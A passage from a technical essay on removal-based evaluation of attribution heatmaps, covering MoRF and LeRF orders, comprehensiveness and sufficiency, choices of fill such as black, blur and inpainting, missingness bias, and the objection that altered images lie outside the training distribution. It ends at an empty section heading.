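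A smaller effect of the same kind probably explains why random rankings score slightly below zero in the video paper. Trędowicz and colleagues record 14 points in each direction, with 1/16 to 14/16 of the video inserted or removed, and subtract the MoRF area from the insertion area. When they ranked patches at random within each frame, the difference should have been about zero, but it was between −0.029 and −0.032 on all three datasets. Both curves include videos with 2/16 to 14/16 of the content kept, and these cancel out on average. That leaves a nearly empty video (1/16 kept) on the insertion side and a nearly complete one (15/16 kept) on the MoRF side, which makes the difference negative. The real methods scored between 0.205 and 0.564, so the bias is too small to explain their lead over chance.

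### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Researchers who work on text use a version with only one removal step. DeYoung and colleagues defined it in 2020 for rationales, which are sets of words that an explanation singles out as important. As Shanklin and colleagues write it,

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without the rationale)

sufficiency = s(x) − s(the rationale alone)

where s is the probability of the predicted class. High comprehensiveness is good because the model needed the removed words. Low sufficiency is good, despite the name, because the rationale alone kept the prediction nearly intact.

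A heatmap becomes a rationale when the researcher keeps its k highest-scored features. Comprehensiveness is then the drop at one point of the MoRF curve, and sufficiency is the drop at one point of the LeRF curve. With k = 1, the four-region example gives a comprehensiveness of 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40 and a sufficiency of 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30. With k = 2, they are 0.60 and 0.10. Researchers need to report k because both values depend on it.

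Shanklin and colleagues prove that the two measures can favour opposite explanations of the same prediction. Suppose one feature adds 0.3 to the output, and two redundant features together add 0.7 as long as at least one of them is present. A rationale with only the first feature has a comprehensiveness of 0.3 and a sufficiency of 0.7. A rationale with only one of the redundant features has a comprehensiveness of 0 and a sufficiency of 0.3. Comprehensiveness, where higher is better, favours the first rationale, while sufficiency, where lower is better, favours the second. Neither ranking is wrong, since the first feature is irreplaceable and the redundant feature contributes more to the prediction on its own.

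### Names and directions

The term "deletion" can refer to opposite removal orders, even within one paper. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (Trędowicz, Struski et al., 2026) presents SEAMS, an attribution method that searches for a small set of pixels sufficient to preserve the model's output. The paper's main comparison, called "pixel deletion", removes up to 90% of the image, starting with the least relevant pixels (LeRF), and counts a higher area under the curve as better. SEAMS scored 68.1 on one vision transformer, and the next best method scored 61.9. Another table uses "deletion" in the RISE sense, where the most relevant pixels are removed first and lower is better. The 68.1 doesn't measure how fast the output falls under that order. SEAMS is also designed to find sufficient pixels, so its high score on a test of sufficiency is unsurprising.

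| Name | What the researcher removes | Better score |
|---|---|---|
| AOPC in MoRF order | Highest scores first | High |
| Deletion | Highest scores first | Low |
| Positive perturbation | Highest scores first | Low |
| Comprehensiveness | The top k features, in one step | High |
| AOPC in LeRF order | Lowest scores first | Low |
| Insertion | Lowest scores first, run backwards | High |
| Negative perturbation | Lowest scores first | High |
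| Sufficiency | All but the top k features, in one step | Low |
| "Pixel deletion" with SEAMS | Lowest scores first | High |

The positive and negative perturbation tests come from work on vision transformers and are the accuracy-based tests in *Learn to Rank*.

### Signs, ties and pooled scores

The choice between signed and absolute scores matters even more in LeRF order than in MoRF order. In the earlier example, three regions contribute 5, −4 and 1 to a logit of 2. A signed ranking puts the −4 region last, so LeRF removal starts with it, and the logit goes from 2 to 6, 5 and 0. The output stays high at first, even though the first region removed had the second-largest influence of the three. An absolute ranking puts the region that contributes 1 last, so LeRF removal starts with that region instead, and the logit goes from 2 to 1, 5 and 0.

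Signed LeRF removal tests whether the bottom regions support the class, while absolute LeRF removal tests whether they influence it at all. Bach and colleagues used the absolute version in 2015 when they flipped the pixels with scores closest to zero. The choice of ranking also changes the combined score, which is the area between the curves. For the same perfect heatmap, this area is 4.5 with signed ranking and 2 with absolute ranking, so comparing a signed score for one method with an absolute score for another would be meaningless.

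Martino and Tschiatschek use both absolute and signed scores in one paper. For insertion and deletion, they score each pixel by the largest absolute value among its three colour channels. They keep the signs for infidelity, a test that compares the change in output predicted by the heatmap with the change caused by small random disturbances. The signs are needed to predict whether the output will rise or fall. Taking the largest absolute value also differs from adding the channels, since a pixel with channel scores of 0.5, −0.5 and 0 gets a score of 0.5 under their rule but 0 if the scores are added.

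Tied scores also affect the two orders differently. *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (Danese, Lombardi and Di Noia, 2026) describes a method that gives many patches identical scores, often zero, and breaks the ties by adding a second, denser heatmap with a small weight. Without the second heatmap, insertion got worse by 0.028 on ResNet-50 and by 0.044 on VGG-16, while deletion improved by 0.003 on both. This makes sense if most ties are near the bottom of the ranking. MoRF then removes the tied patches last, after most of the output is gone, whereas LeRF removes them early, so their order affects a long stretch of the curve.

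Ties can also make a more thorough explanation look worse. Trędowicz and colleagues kept only the 10% of pixels that SEAMS ranked highest and filled in the rest. The model's probability for its class was 79.6% after 50 search steps and 73.1% after 500. They attribute the decline to sparser results, which rank fewer pixels. If SEAMS scores only 6% of the pixels, the tie-breaking rule determines the other 4%.

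The fairest remedy is probably to break ties at random several times and average the results. Danese and colleagues do this in a different test, which checks whether the highest-scored pixel lies on the annotated object. They use the same 20 random orders for all methods. Counting a hit whenever any of the tied pixels lay on the object would give a uniform heatmap a perfect score. In a removal test, averaging over several orders multiplies the number of model runs.

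Researchers can also score a region by the maximum of its pixel scores instead of their sum or mean, which can change the order even when all patches have the same size. Suppose one patch of 9 by 9 pixels has a single pixel with a score of 81 and zeros elsewhere, and another has a score of 2 everywhere. The first patch ranks higher by the maximum, but the second ranks higher by the mean, 2 to 1. If the pixel scores are shares of the output, the mean gives the right order, because removing the second patch should lower the output more. Using the maximum keeps small details from being averaged away, but it also means that one noisy pixel can move a whole patch up the order.

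Segments of unequal size should be ranked by the sum of their pixel scores if the curve's horizontal axis counts removed segments, and by the mean if it shows the share of pixels removed, at least where contributions simply add up. Suppose the scores sum to 10 in a segment of 1,000 pixels and to 5 in a segment of 100 pixels. Removing the large segment lowers the output more in one step, so it should go first when the axis counts segments. The small one lowers the output five times as much per pixel, so it should go first when the axis shows the share of pixels removed.

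### Pixels, patches or segments

Removing single pixels uses all the detail in a heatmap, but it also makes the test sensitive to patterns that have little to do with evidence. *Learn to Rank* describes a network trained to produce heatmaps with good deletion and insertion scores. During training, its developers averaged the heatmap scores over a grid of between 7 by 7 and 28 by 28 cells, or patches 32 to 8 pixels wide, because a network that ranked single pixels could have learned fine speckles that exploit weaknesses of the classifier. They also changed the grid's size and position at random so that the network could not adapt to one grid.

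Removing single pixels can leave speckles in the image. Removing patches avoids this but introduces arbitrary borders. If a border cuts through a bird's head, each patch gets half of the head's relevance, and both may rank below a patch that contains a whole wing. Repeating the test with a shifted grid would show whether the result depends on where the borders fall.

Patches can also be too large to test where a heatmap places relevance within them. A 16 by 16 grid divides a photograph 224 pixels wide into patches 14 pixels wide. On an image 8,192 pixels wide, the same grid produces patches 512 pixels wide, and a detail 16 pixels wide fills about a thousandth of a patch. The test could not distinguish a heatmap that marks the detail exactly from one that spreads the same relevance over the whole patch.

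Segments follow the outlines of objects, so they avoid cutting a head in half, and removing one is more like removing an object than removing a square is. But they depend on a segmentation algorithm with its own settings, and their unequal sizes introduce the pooling problem. A segment's outline can also remain visible after its contents are removed. Square patches are easier to reproduce and are the more sensible default unless the question is about whole objects.

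Any choice of region size can favour some methods over others. Samek and colleagues found that the method in second place changed with the patch size. In video, the choice of region can also change which method comes first. Trędowicz and colleagues compared READ, their own attribution method, with a version of LRP on a dataset of instructional videos. When they removed whole frames, READ had the larger gap between insertion and MoRF (0.298 against 0.253). When they removed patches within each frame, the LRP version had the larger gap (0.564 against 0.467). These results are compatible because finding the right moment and finding the right place are different tasks. A researcher should therefore decide what users will look for in the heatmap before choosing a region.

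### Step size and how much to remove

Step size is separate from region size, because one step can remove several regions before the model runs again. Larger steps save time but show the curve in less detail. *Learn to Rank* trained versions of its network with 4, 8, 16 and 32 steps per curve. The insertion score improved up to 16 steps and then nearly levelled off. This result concerns training, but it suggests that 16 evenly spaced points describe the average curve reasonably well for photographs of 224 by 224 pixels. They may be too few for a single image whose output drops sharply within the first few per cent of pixels removed.

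How much of the image to remove depends on the order. In MoRF order, a faithful heatmap should produce most of the fall early, so stopping at 15% or 20% loses little and avoids the most heavily damaged images. A LeRF run that stopped there would have removed mostly background. Its informative part comes late, when only the top regions remain, which is presumably why the SEAMS comparison continues to 90%. Researchers who want the area between the curves should run both orders to the end, or at least cover the same shares of kept pixels in both.

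#### When the evidence is tiny

Evenly spaced steps fail when the evidence covers a tiny part of a very large image. Danese and colleagues note that the relevant evidence in high-resolution images may occupy less than 0.01% of the area. Their images include microscope slides of lymph nodes with 1.0 to 5.5 billion pixels, in which a model is used to detect tumour tissue. For ordinary photographs, they remove 1% of the pixels, or 502 pixels, at a time. On a large image, the first 1% can include all the evidence, and the curve then cannot show whether the heatmap ranked it first.

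For example, in an image of 8,192 by 8,192 pixels, or about 67 million in total, evidence that covers 0.01% of the image takes up about 6,700 pixels, a square about 82 pixels wide. Heatmap A ranks these pixels first, while heatmap B ranks 600,000 irrelevant pixels above them. If each step removes 1% of the image, about 671,000 pixels, the first step removes all the evidence with either heatmap, and the two get practically the same score.

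To avoid this, Danese and colleagues space the removed shares logarithmically, from 2^−18 of the image up to all of it. On an image of this size, 2^−18 is 256 pixels, a square 16 pixels wide. If each step doubles the removed share, 19 points cover the whole range. With heatmap A, the evidence is gone by the sixth point, after 8,192 pixels. With heatmap B, all of it is still there at the twelfth point, and it is gone at the thirteenth. The curves are far apart, and the test takes 19 runs of the model instead of 100.

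They use this scale for images up to 8,192 pixels wide, and plot the output against the logarithm of the removed share. They rescale the output so that the unaltered image scores 1 and the fully grey one scores 0. On photographs of industrial parts with defects, the area under the curve was 0.737 for their method and 0.927 for a random heatmap. LIME, an established method, scored 1.130 because its removals often raised the output above its starting value. For whole slides, they use a simpler method, dividing the tissue into patches of 224 by 224 pixels, removing the highest-ranked 0.1% to 10%, and averaging the model's tumour probability over that range.

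A logarithmic scale biases the score heavily towards the top of the ranking, because going from 256 to 512 removed pixels takes up as much of the axis as going from half the image to all of it. The score also depends on where the scale starts. Starting at 2^−10 instead of 2^−18 would cut off eight doublings and change every area, so scores from different papers are comparable only if the range is the same. For LeRF removal, the scale has to be reversed so that its steps follow the share of the image that remains, because the fall comes when very little is left.

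## Choosing what replaces the removed pixels

Most image classifiers need a value for every pixel. A convolutional network such as ResNet-50 slides filters across a complete grid of numbers, so a researcher can remove a pixel only by replacing its value. A removal test therefore measures how the output changes when the model receives the replacement values instead of the original ones.

In a linear model, where each pixel contributes its weight times its value, w_i · x_i, replacing pixel i with the value b_i lowers the output by

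w_i · (x_i − b_i).

The drop depends on both the pixel's weight and the difference between its value and the fill value. If the two values are equal, removing the pixel changes nothing, however large its weight is.

### A black object on a white ground

Suppose an image has four regions, two containing a black object (value 0) and two containing white background (value 1). The model detects dark shapes on light backgrounds. It outputs the average brightness of the background regions minus that of the object regions, which is 1 for the unaltered image. One heatmap ranks the object regions first, and another ranks the background regions first.

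| Fill | Outputs, object first | Outputs, ground first |
|---|---|---|
| Black (0) | 1, 1, 1, 0.5, 0 | 1, 0.5, 0, 0, 0 |
| White (1) | 1, 0.5, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 0.5, 0 |
| Mid-grey (0.5) | 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25, 0 | 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25, 0 |

With a black fill, the heatmap that marks the object gets an AOPC of 0.30 and the one that marks the ground gets 0.70. A white fill swaps the two scores, and a grey fill gives both heatmaps 0.50. The model relies on the contrast between object and ground, so both regions matter, and the object heatmap scores lower with a black fill only because that fill cannot remove the object.

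Some attribution methods have the same blind spot. Integrated gradients multiplies each pixel's accumulated gradient by the difference between the pixel and a baseline image, so pixels that match the baseline get no relevance. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) demonstrates this with Inception V4, an ImageNet classifier. With a black baseline, the heatmap for a killer whale leaves out the black parts of the whale. Changing the baseline to another colour moves the blind spot to that colour. The paper also gives the example of a medical model that has learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. With a baseline of 0, a blood sugar of 0 gets no relevance, although that level would be fatal.

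A test cannot reveal a blind spot that it shares with the attribution method. In the example above, integrated gradients with a black baseline gives each ground region a relevance of 0.5 and each object region 0. This heatmap gets the best possible score with a black fill and the worst possible score with a white one.

Sturmfels and colleagues compared several baselines for integrated gradients by removing the top-ranked pixels from 1,000 correctly classified images. Baselines drawn from training images or from uniform noise did better than most others. A blurred baseline did equally well when the test also used blur as its fill. In *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024) measured how much a method gains from using the same fill as the test. They tested Shapley values on a ResNet-50, filling removed pixels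 with values computed from neighbouring pixels. The symmetric relevance gain was 0.47 when the Shapley values used the same fill and 0.40 when they used the dataset's mean colour. LRP, which needs no fill, scored 0.35, so Shapley values ranked higher with either fill.

### What each fill assumes and leaves behind

Filling the removed pixels with black takes almost no computation, and each step needs one run of the model. It assumes that values near zero are neutral. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) point out in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* that this assumption comes from simple models, and that black is an arbitrary choice when the fill covers only part of the image or the model has bias terms. Black patches also leave hard edges, which a convolutional network can detect as shapes.

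A zero fill can produce different colours depending on whether the zeros are inserted before or after the image is normalised. Many image pipelines normalise by subtracting the dataset's mean colour and dividing by its standard deviation before the network receives the image. With the usual ImageNet settings, zeros inserted before this step are black and become about −2, while zeros inserted after it are mid-grey. A paper that reports a zero fill should say which it used.

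Filling with the dataset mean takes as little computation as filling with black, and the mean is closer to a typical pixel, so it usually changes the image less. It does little to remove objects of roughly that colour, such as the koala and the grey road that Bach and colleagues mention. A mean-coloured square on a bright background still has visible edges.

Filling removed pixels with uniform noise avoids choosing a single colour, but the result varies between draws, so the test must be repeated. With ten draws, 100 removal steps take 1,000 runs of the model per image. In a linear model with pixel values between 0 and 1, the average over many draws matches the result of a mid-grey fill, because replacing pixel i reduces the output by w_i · (x_i − 0.5) on average, where w_i is the pixel's weight and x_i is its original value. Deep networks are not linear, so the two results need not match,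 and the networks may also respond to the grain of the noise, a texture rare in photographs.

Blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours. The researcher blurs the photograph once and takes every fill from that copy, which requires little computation. Using blur assumes that the evidence lies in fine detail. Smooth areas hardly change, and Sturmfels and colleagues warn that a blurred baseline can favour pixels that differ from their neighbours. Blur can also leave much of the evidence in place. Jain and colleagues blurred whole ImageNet photographs with a standard deviation of 10 pixels and could still roughly recognise the objects. A small drop in the model's score may therefore mean that the region was unimportant or that the blur was too mild.

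Colours drawn from the image make the fill less conspicuous. Blücher and colleagues fill each region with a single colour picked at random from the photograph. The result depends on the colour drawn, so a stable average requires several draws. Some draws will also pick the object's own colour, for example filling part of a yellow bird with plain yellow.

A patch from another training image is real image content, but it can contain evidence for another class, such as part of a duck pasted into a photograph of a dog. In the experiments by Blücher and colleagues, the model's output fell steeply with this fill even when they removed regions at random. They attribute this to the contradiction between the kept and pasted content, since each looks natural on its own. Averaging over many training images reduces the influence of any one of them, but each additional image requires more computation.

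Classical inpainting fills the gap by extending the surrounding image into it. The best-known version is Alexandru Telea's 2004 algorithm, which is included in the OpenCV software library. It works inwards from the border of the gap and sets each missing pixel to a weighted combination of known pixels nearby. It gives the same result every time, but the researcher has to run it again after each removal because the gap has grown. It assumes that the image continues smoothly, which works well for a small gap in a clear sky but turns a large one into a smear. If the gap lies inside an object, the algorithm fills it with the object's colour. Noisy linear imputation is a related method that also estimates each missing pixel from its neighbours but adds some noise.

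Diffusion inpainting fills the gap with a generative model that starts from random noise and removes it in many small steps until the content looks plausible. Its results look the most natural of all the fills. The researcher needs a model trained on similar images, has to run it again for every mask, and should average over several results because each one differs. Blücher and colleagues describe the increase in computation as drastic. The generated content can also contain evidence for the explained class or for another one.

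The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) recommends blur and inpainting as good candidates but notes that researchers have not agreed on the best way to erase information. Both methods also have settings, such as the strength of the blur or the choice of inpainting model, that can change the result.

### Marginal and conditional fills

Fills also differ in whether they take the kept pixels into account. Let x_K stand for the kept pixels, x_R for the removed ones and z for the values that replace them. A marginal fill draws z from the distribution of x_R over all images, and the averaged prediction is

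f_marg(x_K) = E_{z ~ p(x_R)} [ f(x_K, z) ].

A conditional fill draws z only from values that fit the kept pixels:

f_cond(x_K) = E_{z ~ p(x_R | x_K)} [ f(x_K, z) ].

Here E stands for the average over all possible draws, which the researcher approximates with a limited number.

| Fill | What determines its values | Draws per step |
|---|---|---|
| Black or dataset mean | A fixed choice | One |
| Uniform noise | Chance | Several |
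| Patch from a training image | Another image, picked by chance | Several |
| Colour from the image | The colours in the photograph, and chance | Several |
| Blur | The removed pixels and their neighbours | One |
| Telea inpainting | The kept pixels around the gap | One |
| Diffusion inpainting | The kept pixels, and chance | Several |

A patch from a training image is the standard example of a marginal fill. Blücher and colleagues also classify the dataset mean as marginal, and they classify colours from the image and both kinds of inpainting as conditional. Blur fits neither formula well, because its values depend on the pixels it is supposed to remove.

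The conditional average has a convenient interpretation when f is the probability of a class. If that probability is correct for every complete image, then

∫ p(c | x_K, z) · p(z | x_K) dz = p(c | x_K),

which is the probability of class c for someone who knows only the kept pixels. This doesn't hold for logits, and it requires draws from the true conditional distribution, which a diffusion model only approximates.

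Filling in removed pixels based on the kept pixels can hide which pixels the model uses. For example, a dataset might contain only two-pixel images, half of them (1, 1) and half (0, 0), and the model might output the value of the first pixel and ignore the second. If the first pixel of (1, 1) is removed, a conditional fill replaces it with a 1, because the second pixel is 1, so the output stays at 1. Removing only the second pixel doesn't change the output either. With both pixels removed, the average output is 0.5. The output after zero, one and two removals is therefore 1, 1 and 0.5, whichever pixel is removed first, so the test cannot identify the pixel that the model uses.

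A marginal fill replaces the first pixel with 0 half the time. The outputs are then 1, 0.5, 0.5 if the first pixel is removed first and 1, 1, 0.5 if the second one is, so the test identifies the right pixel. To do this, it has to run the model on the image (0, 1), which never occurs in the data. The model in this example handles that image correctly, but a real network might not.

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, describe the same problem with photographs. Suppose a classifier recognises huskies only by the snow behind them. A faithful heatmap marks the snow, so the test removes the snow first. The inpainting model then paints new snow to match the rest of the photograph, so the classifier's output hardly falls. If the test removes the dog instead, the model may fill the gap with more snow, which adds evidence for "husky". In another of their examples, a scattered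 mask and a more structured one led to reconstructions with the same content, so two very different heatmaps would get about the same score.

Blücher and colleagues are more favourable to diffusion inpainting. They removed random regions from images and found that a vision transformer responded to the diffusion fill much as it did when they left the regions out, even in its intermediate layers. This is good evidence that the fill itself adds little disturbance on average. It does not resolve the problem in the husky case, because the removed regions there can be predicted from the rest of the photograph. A conditional fill is suitable for measuring how much the kept pixels reveal about the class, but it can be misleading when used to find which pixels the network relies on, especially when the network may rely on the background.

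### When the fill itself suggests a class

Jain and colleagues studied how covering parts of an image with a fill affects a network's predictions. They compared ResNet-50 with ViT-S, a vision transformer of similar size, on 10,000 images from the ImageNet validation set. They divided each 224 by 224 pixel image into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. They removed patches either in random order or in the order given by a ResNet-50 gradient heatmap, starting with the most or least relevant patches. They blacked out the removed patches for ResNet-50 and left them out of the input for ViT-S.

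When half of each image was blacked out at random, ResNet-50's predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". Its predictions for the intact images had been spread roughly evenly over the 1,000 classes, and ViT-S's predictions stayed roughly even after the removal. ResNet-50 classified a photograph of a flatworm as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which patches were black. Jain and colleagues call this effect, in which the network responds to the pattern of the fill instead of the visible part of the image, missingness bias.

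ResNet-50 changed its predictions quickly even when the least relevant patches were removed first. Once a quarter of the image was black, its new predictions were mostly unrelated to the original class in WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning. When ViT-S changed its prediction, the new class was usually related to the original.

Filling with the dataset mean, one random colour per image or a random colour for each pixel gave results close to those with black. Blur reduced the bias but did not remove it. The bias was also weaker with very large patches. It also appeared in VGG-16 and Inception V3.

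Missingness bias can make a removal test useless. Jain and colleagues tested heatmaps from LIME, an attribution method that fits a simple model to the network's outputs for many partly covered copies of an image. They removed the top-ranked patches and counted how often the prediction changed. On ResNet-50, the network's own heatmaps did no better than heatmaps from ViT-S, a vision transformer, or even random ones. On ViT-S, the network's own heatmaps did best, followed by those of a copy trained from a different random start, while random heatmaps changed few predictions.

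A test with a crude fill can still succeed. Samek and colleagues used noise in their 2015 comparison, and LRP clearly beat the random baseline. But they removed smaller patches and only a small part of each image, and they recorded the score instead of counting changed predictions. If a heatmap does no better than random order, the researcher should check whether the fill is the cause before rejecting the heatmap.

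The bias can also affect the random baseline. Removing pixels in random order scatters holes over the whole image, while most heatmaps produce connected holes. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* suggests that scattered holes may confuse a model more than orderly removal does. This might help explain why, in Wang and Wang's test, removing random pixels initially lowered VGG-16's score faster than removing pixels in Grad-CAM's order.

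The bias also depends on how the network was trained. Blücher and colleagues compared two versions of ResNet-50. The standard version lost confidence quickly as mean-coloured regions spread over the image. The other was trained with a newer procedure that used heavily altered images, and it kept confidently predicting the correct class even when the fill covered much of the photograph. The researchers conclude that people cannot judge a fill by looking at it, because its effect depends on the model.

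The size and shape of the regions also matter. In the same study, plain colours and training-image patches disturbed the standard ResNet-50 less when the regions were large, while both kinds of inpainting worked better with small ones. When the regions followed the outlines of objects, the original class kept a higher probability under the three simple fills, probably because the outline revealed the object. The choice of fill still had the largest effect. By the study's measure of spread, it changed the average output under random removal by 0.188, compared with 0.074 for the number of regions, 0.055 for the model and 0.037 for the shape.

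### Leaving patches out of a vision transformer

A vision transformer can work without replacement pixels. It cuts the image into patches and turns each patch into a token, a list of numbers that also encodes the patch's position. Because the later layers accept any number of tokens, researchers can remove a patch by deleting its token. The remaining tokens keep their original positions.

The comparison by Jain and colleagues changed both the network and the way of removing patches, so they also ran ViT-S with black patches. This model showed far less bias than ResNet-50, and dropping the tokens instead reduced the bias further, so much of the improvement comes from the network itself. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) gives an example of the same contrast, in which vision transformers still classified the images correctly after losing tokens,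 while ResNet-50 assigned the masked versions to plausible but wrong classes.

Dropping tokens is the cleanest option for a vision transformer, but it cannot remove a region smaller than one patch of the network's own grid. When a region did not line up with the grid, Jain and colleagues dropped every token it touched, which removed slightly more than intended. The method also cannot help explain a convolutional network, since results for a vision transformer provide little evidence about a different model.

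### Removing words from text

Text models also work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A researcher can delete a token and close the gap, and the model still receives a normal sequence. But the deletion shifts all later words and can create a new sentence. Deleting "not" from "the film is not good" leaves "the film is good", so the output changes because of the new sentence's meaning as well as the missing word.

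Replacing a removed word with a mask token keeps the other words in place. Models such as BERT learned to handle this token during their original training by predicting hidden words. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024) use it for BERT and two related models in *Normalized AOPC*. GPT-2 has neither a mask token nor a padding token, so they replace removed words with its end-of-sequence token. That token has a meaning of its own, because it normally marks the end of a text. A difference in score between GPT-2 and BERT could therefore come partly from the different replacement tokens.

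### The search for a neutral fill

Picard and colleagues compared 11 ways to fill in removed pixels, including plain colours, noise and shuffled pixels. They scored more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 ImageNet photographs with a ResNet-50, and the methods' ranking by deletion score changed considerably with the fill.

They also argue that the problem exists even in a linear model. They prove that ranking pixels by weight times value gives the best deletion score with a zero fill, which agrees with the formula at the start of this section. They also state that ranking by weight alone, as a gradient heatmap does, is best when the researcher adds noise between 0 and 1 to the pixel. On average, this noise changes the output by w_i / 2, so the best order does depend only on the weights. But the most negative weights would have to come first, because adding a positive number to a pixel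 with a positive weight raises the output. Adding noise also leaves the original value in place. If the noise replaces the pixel, the average drop is w_i · (x_i − 0.5), and in general neither ranking is best. Their main point still holds, because different fills call for different orders.

The same paper checks a fill by giving the model an image made entirely of it. A neutral fill should produce almost equal outputs for all classes, but most of the eight fills tested this way led a ResNet-50 to predict some class with confidence. The check takes little compute and is worth running before any removal test. Passing it is not enough, because a fill that is neutral on its own can still form a crossword pattern next to real pixels.

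Picard and colleagues then built a fill for each network. They searched for an image that makes every input to the network's last layer zero, so that only that layer's bias terms produce the output. To keep the image fairly natural, they fixed the strength of each spatial frequency at the dataset's average and adjusted only its phase. The resulting images differed greatly between networks. Existing fills that removed more information also moved the image further from the training data, and the new fill balanced the two better. Part of this advantage is built in, because they measured removed information by how low the logits fell, and the search had already driven the last layer's inputs to zero.

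Changing the fill matters most when two methods are nearly tied. In *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested three relatives of integrated gradients on CIFAR-10. With a zero fill, a method based on a diffusion model had the best deletion score, 0.444, and their own method scored 0.456. With a blurred fill, their method came first. The reported spread around each zero-fill score was more than 0.9, so the gap of 0.012 doesn't justify preferring either method. Integrated gradients scored 0.670 with the zero fill, and its gap from the other two is also smaller than the spread.

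For a convolutional network, a sensible minimum is to run the test with one plain colour and one kind of inpainting, because their typical errors go in opposite directions. A plain colour can lower the output by introducing a foreign pattern, while inpainting can keep it high by restoring the evidence. If a heatmap clearly beats random order with both fills, neither error alone is likely to explain its score.

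## The objection that altered images are unlike the training data

A classifier normally learns from intact photographs, but a removal test gives it photographs with black squares, grey speckles or smeared patches. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, set out the standard objection. Machine learning assumes that training and test data come from the same distribution, and removing pixels breaks that assumption. The output may then fall because the removed pixels were informative, or only because the network handles the strange image badly.

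In full, the argument has four steps.

1. Removing pixels produces an out-of-distribution input, meaning an image unlike the data the model learned from.
2. The model's output for such an image need not track how much evidence the removal destroyed.
3. A fall in the output may therefore show that the image is unfamiliar, not that evidence is gone.
4. The size of this effect depends on the mask, the pattern of removed and kept pixels. Different heatmaps produce different masks, so subtracting one random baseline from all of them does not cancel it.

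Few researchers dispute that the altered images are unusual. Samek led the 2015 work on region perturbation, and a paper he later co-wrote, *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020), concedes that altered images may lie outside the training distribution and lead to unreliable predictions. The digits used by Bach and colleagues were a partial exception, because their network had been trained on digits with random black and white pixels.

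The best evidence that outputs can stop tracking the evidence comes from Hooker and colleagues. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the mean colour, and ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks that they trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining tenth of the pixels was therefore enough to classify most of the photographs, but the original network could not use it. (Hooker and colleagues built a separate test, ROAR, on this kind of retraining.)

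Unfamiliar images can also push the output up. Qiu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI*, mention a digit classifier that can be 91% confident about an image of pure noise. So when removing pixels makes an image unfamiliar, the change in output may understate the loss of evidence as well as exaggerate it.

### Scattered and compact masks

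If unfamiliarity lowered the output equally for every mask, comparing each heatmap with a random removal order would solve the problem. The invented numbers below show what happens when the effect differs between masks. For simplicity, I assume that the effects of the two causes can be added together.

| Mask | Fall from lost evidence | Fall from unfamiliarity | Total fall | Gain over random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
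| Heatmap A, compact | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0 |
| Heatmap B, scattered | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Random order, scattered | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0 |

Heatmap A finds the most evidence but appears no better than chance, because the random order gets a large fall from its scattered holes.

The comparison by Wang and Wang in which random order initially beat Grad-CAM shows signs of this. They tested six attribution methods on ImageNet photographs, filling the removed pixels once with zeros and once with noise. Gradient sensitivity, deconvolution and guided backpropagation always lowered the score faster than the other three methods, which included Grad-CAM. The three faster methods select isolated pixels, as a random order does, while the slower ones select adjacent pixels.

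That is only a correlation, since the faster methods might also have found better pixels. Wang and Wang therefore made masks that lie between Grad-CAM and random removal. For each image, they took the N pixels with the highest Grad-CAM scores and removed n of them at random. The result is the ordinary Grad-CAM mask when N equals n and a random mask when N covers the whole image. They varied N from 15,000 to 30,000 of the image's 50,176 pixels.

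On average, a fraction n/N of the removed pixels is also in the ordinary Grad-CAM mask of the same size. With n = 9,000 and N = 18,000, for example, half of the removed pixels are among Grad-CAM's top 9,000 and the rest rank lower. If only the ranking mattered, these masks should have lowered the output less than the ordinary masks did.

They lowered it more than Grad-CAM's masks and fully random masks did. Their advantage over Grad-CAM was greatest when n was about half of N and vanished as n approached N, where the two masks become identical. Wang and Wang conclude that the pixels' location and isolation both contribute to the fall.

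They acknowledge that they could not change how isolated the pixels were without also changing which pixels they removed. Grad-CAM's coarse grid may also rank pixels poorly within an object, in which case replacing some of its top pixels with lower-ranked ones would barely change how much evidence is removed. Scattered holes might destroy more evidence, because they damage every part of the object at once. But the retraining result from Hooker and colleagues makes this less likely, since networks can learn to classify photographs with 90% of their pixels missing at random. Together, the two experiments are good evidence that scattered masks lower the output largely by disturbing the network.

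### Integrated gradients and adversarial examples

Removing the pixels a heatmap selects can also disturb the network far more than removing random ones. The 2020 review by Samek and colleagues describes its altered photograph of a Swiss mountain dog as an adversarial example, an image whose visible content clearly does not match the network's output. The review suggests that integrated gradients, whose curve fell fastest and then stalled, finds the pixels the network is most sensitive to, but not the whole pattern that makes the image a dog.

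Such examples are possible partly because an image has so many pixels. If replacing each of 5,018 pixels, a tenth of the image, lowers a logit by 0.002, the logit falls by about 10 in total, although each replacement has little effect. Thousands of pixels chosen at random rarely all push the output in the same direction, so a random baseline cannot correct for this effect.

The review's test filled the removed pixels by simple inpainting, and all the attribution methods did much better than removing pixels in random order. The choice of pixels must therefore have contributed to the early fall with integrated gradients, which scattered holes alone cannot explain.

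As with gradient heatmaps, the scores may still be correct as a measure of sensitivity. But a user who wants to know what made the network recognise a dog needs the evidence in the original photograph, and the later stall suggests that much of it was still there. The review supports its explanation with the shape of the curves and one example image, so the explanation is plausible but not firmly established. Repeating the removal with several different fills would help test it, because an adversarial effect may depend on the exact replacement values, while the effect of removing evidence should persist whichever fill is used.

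### Does it matter, if the model is fixed?

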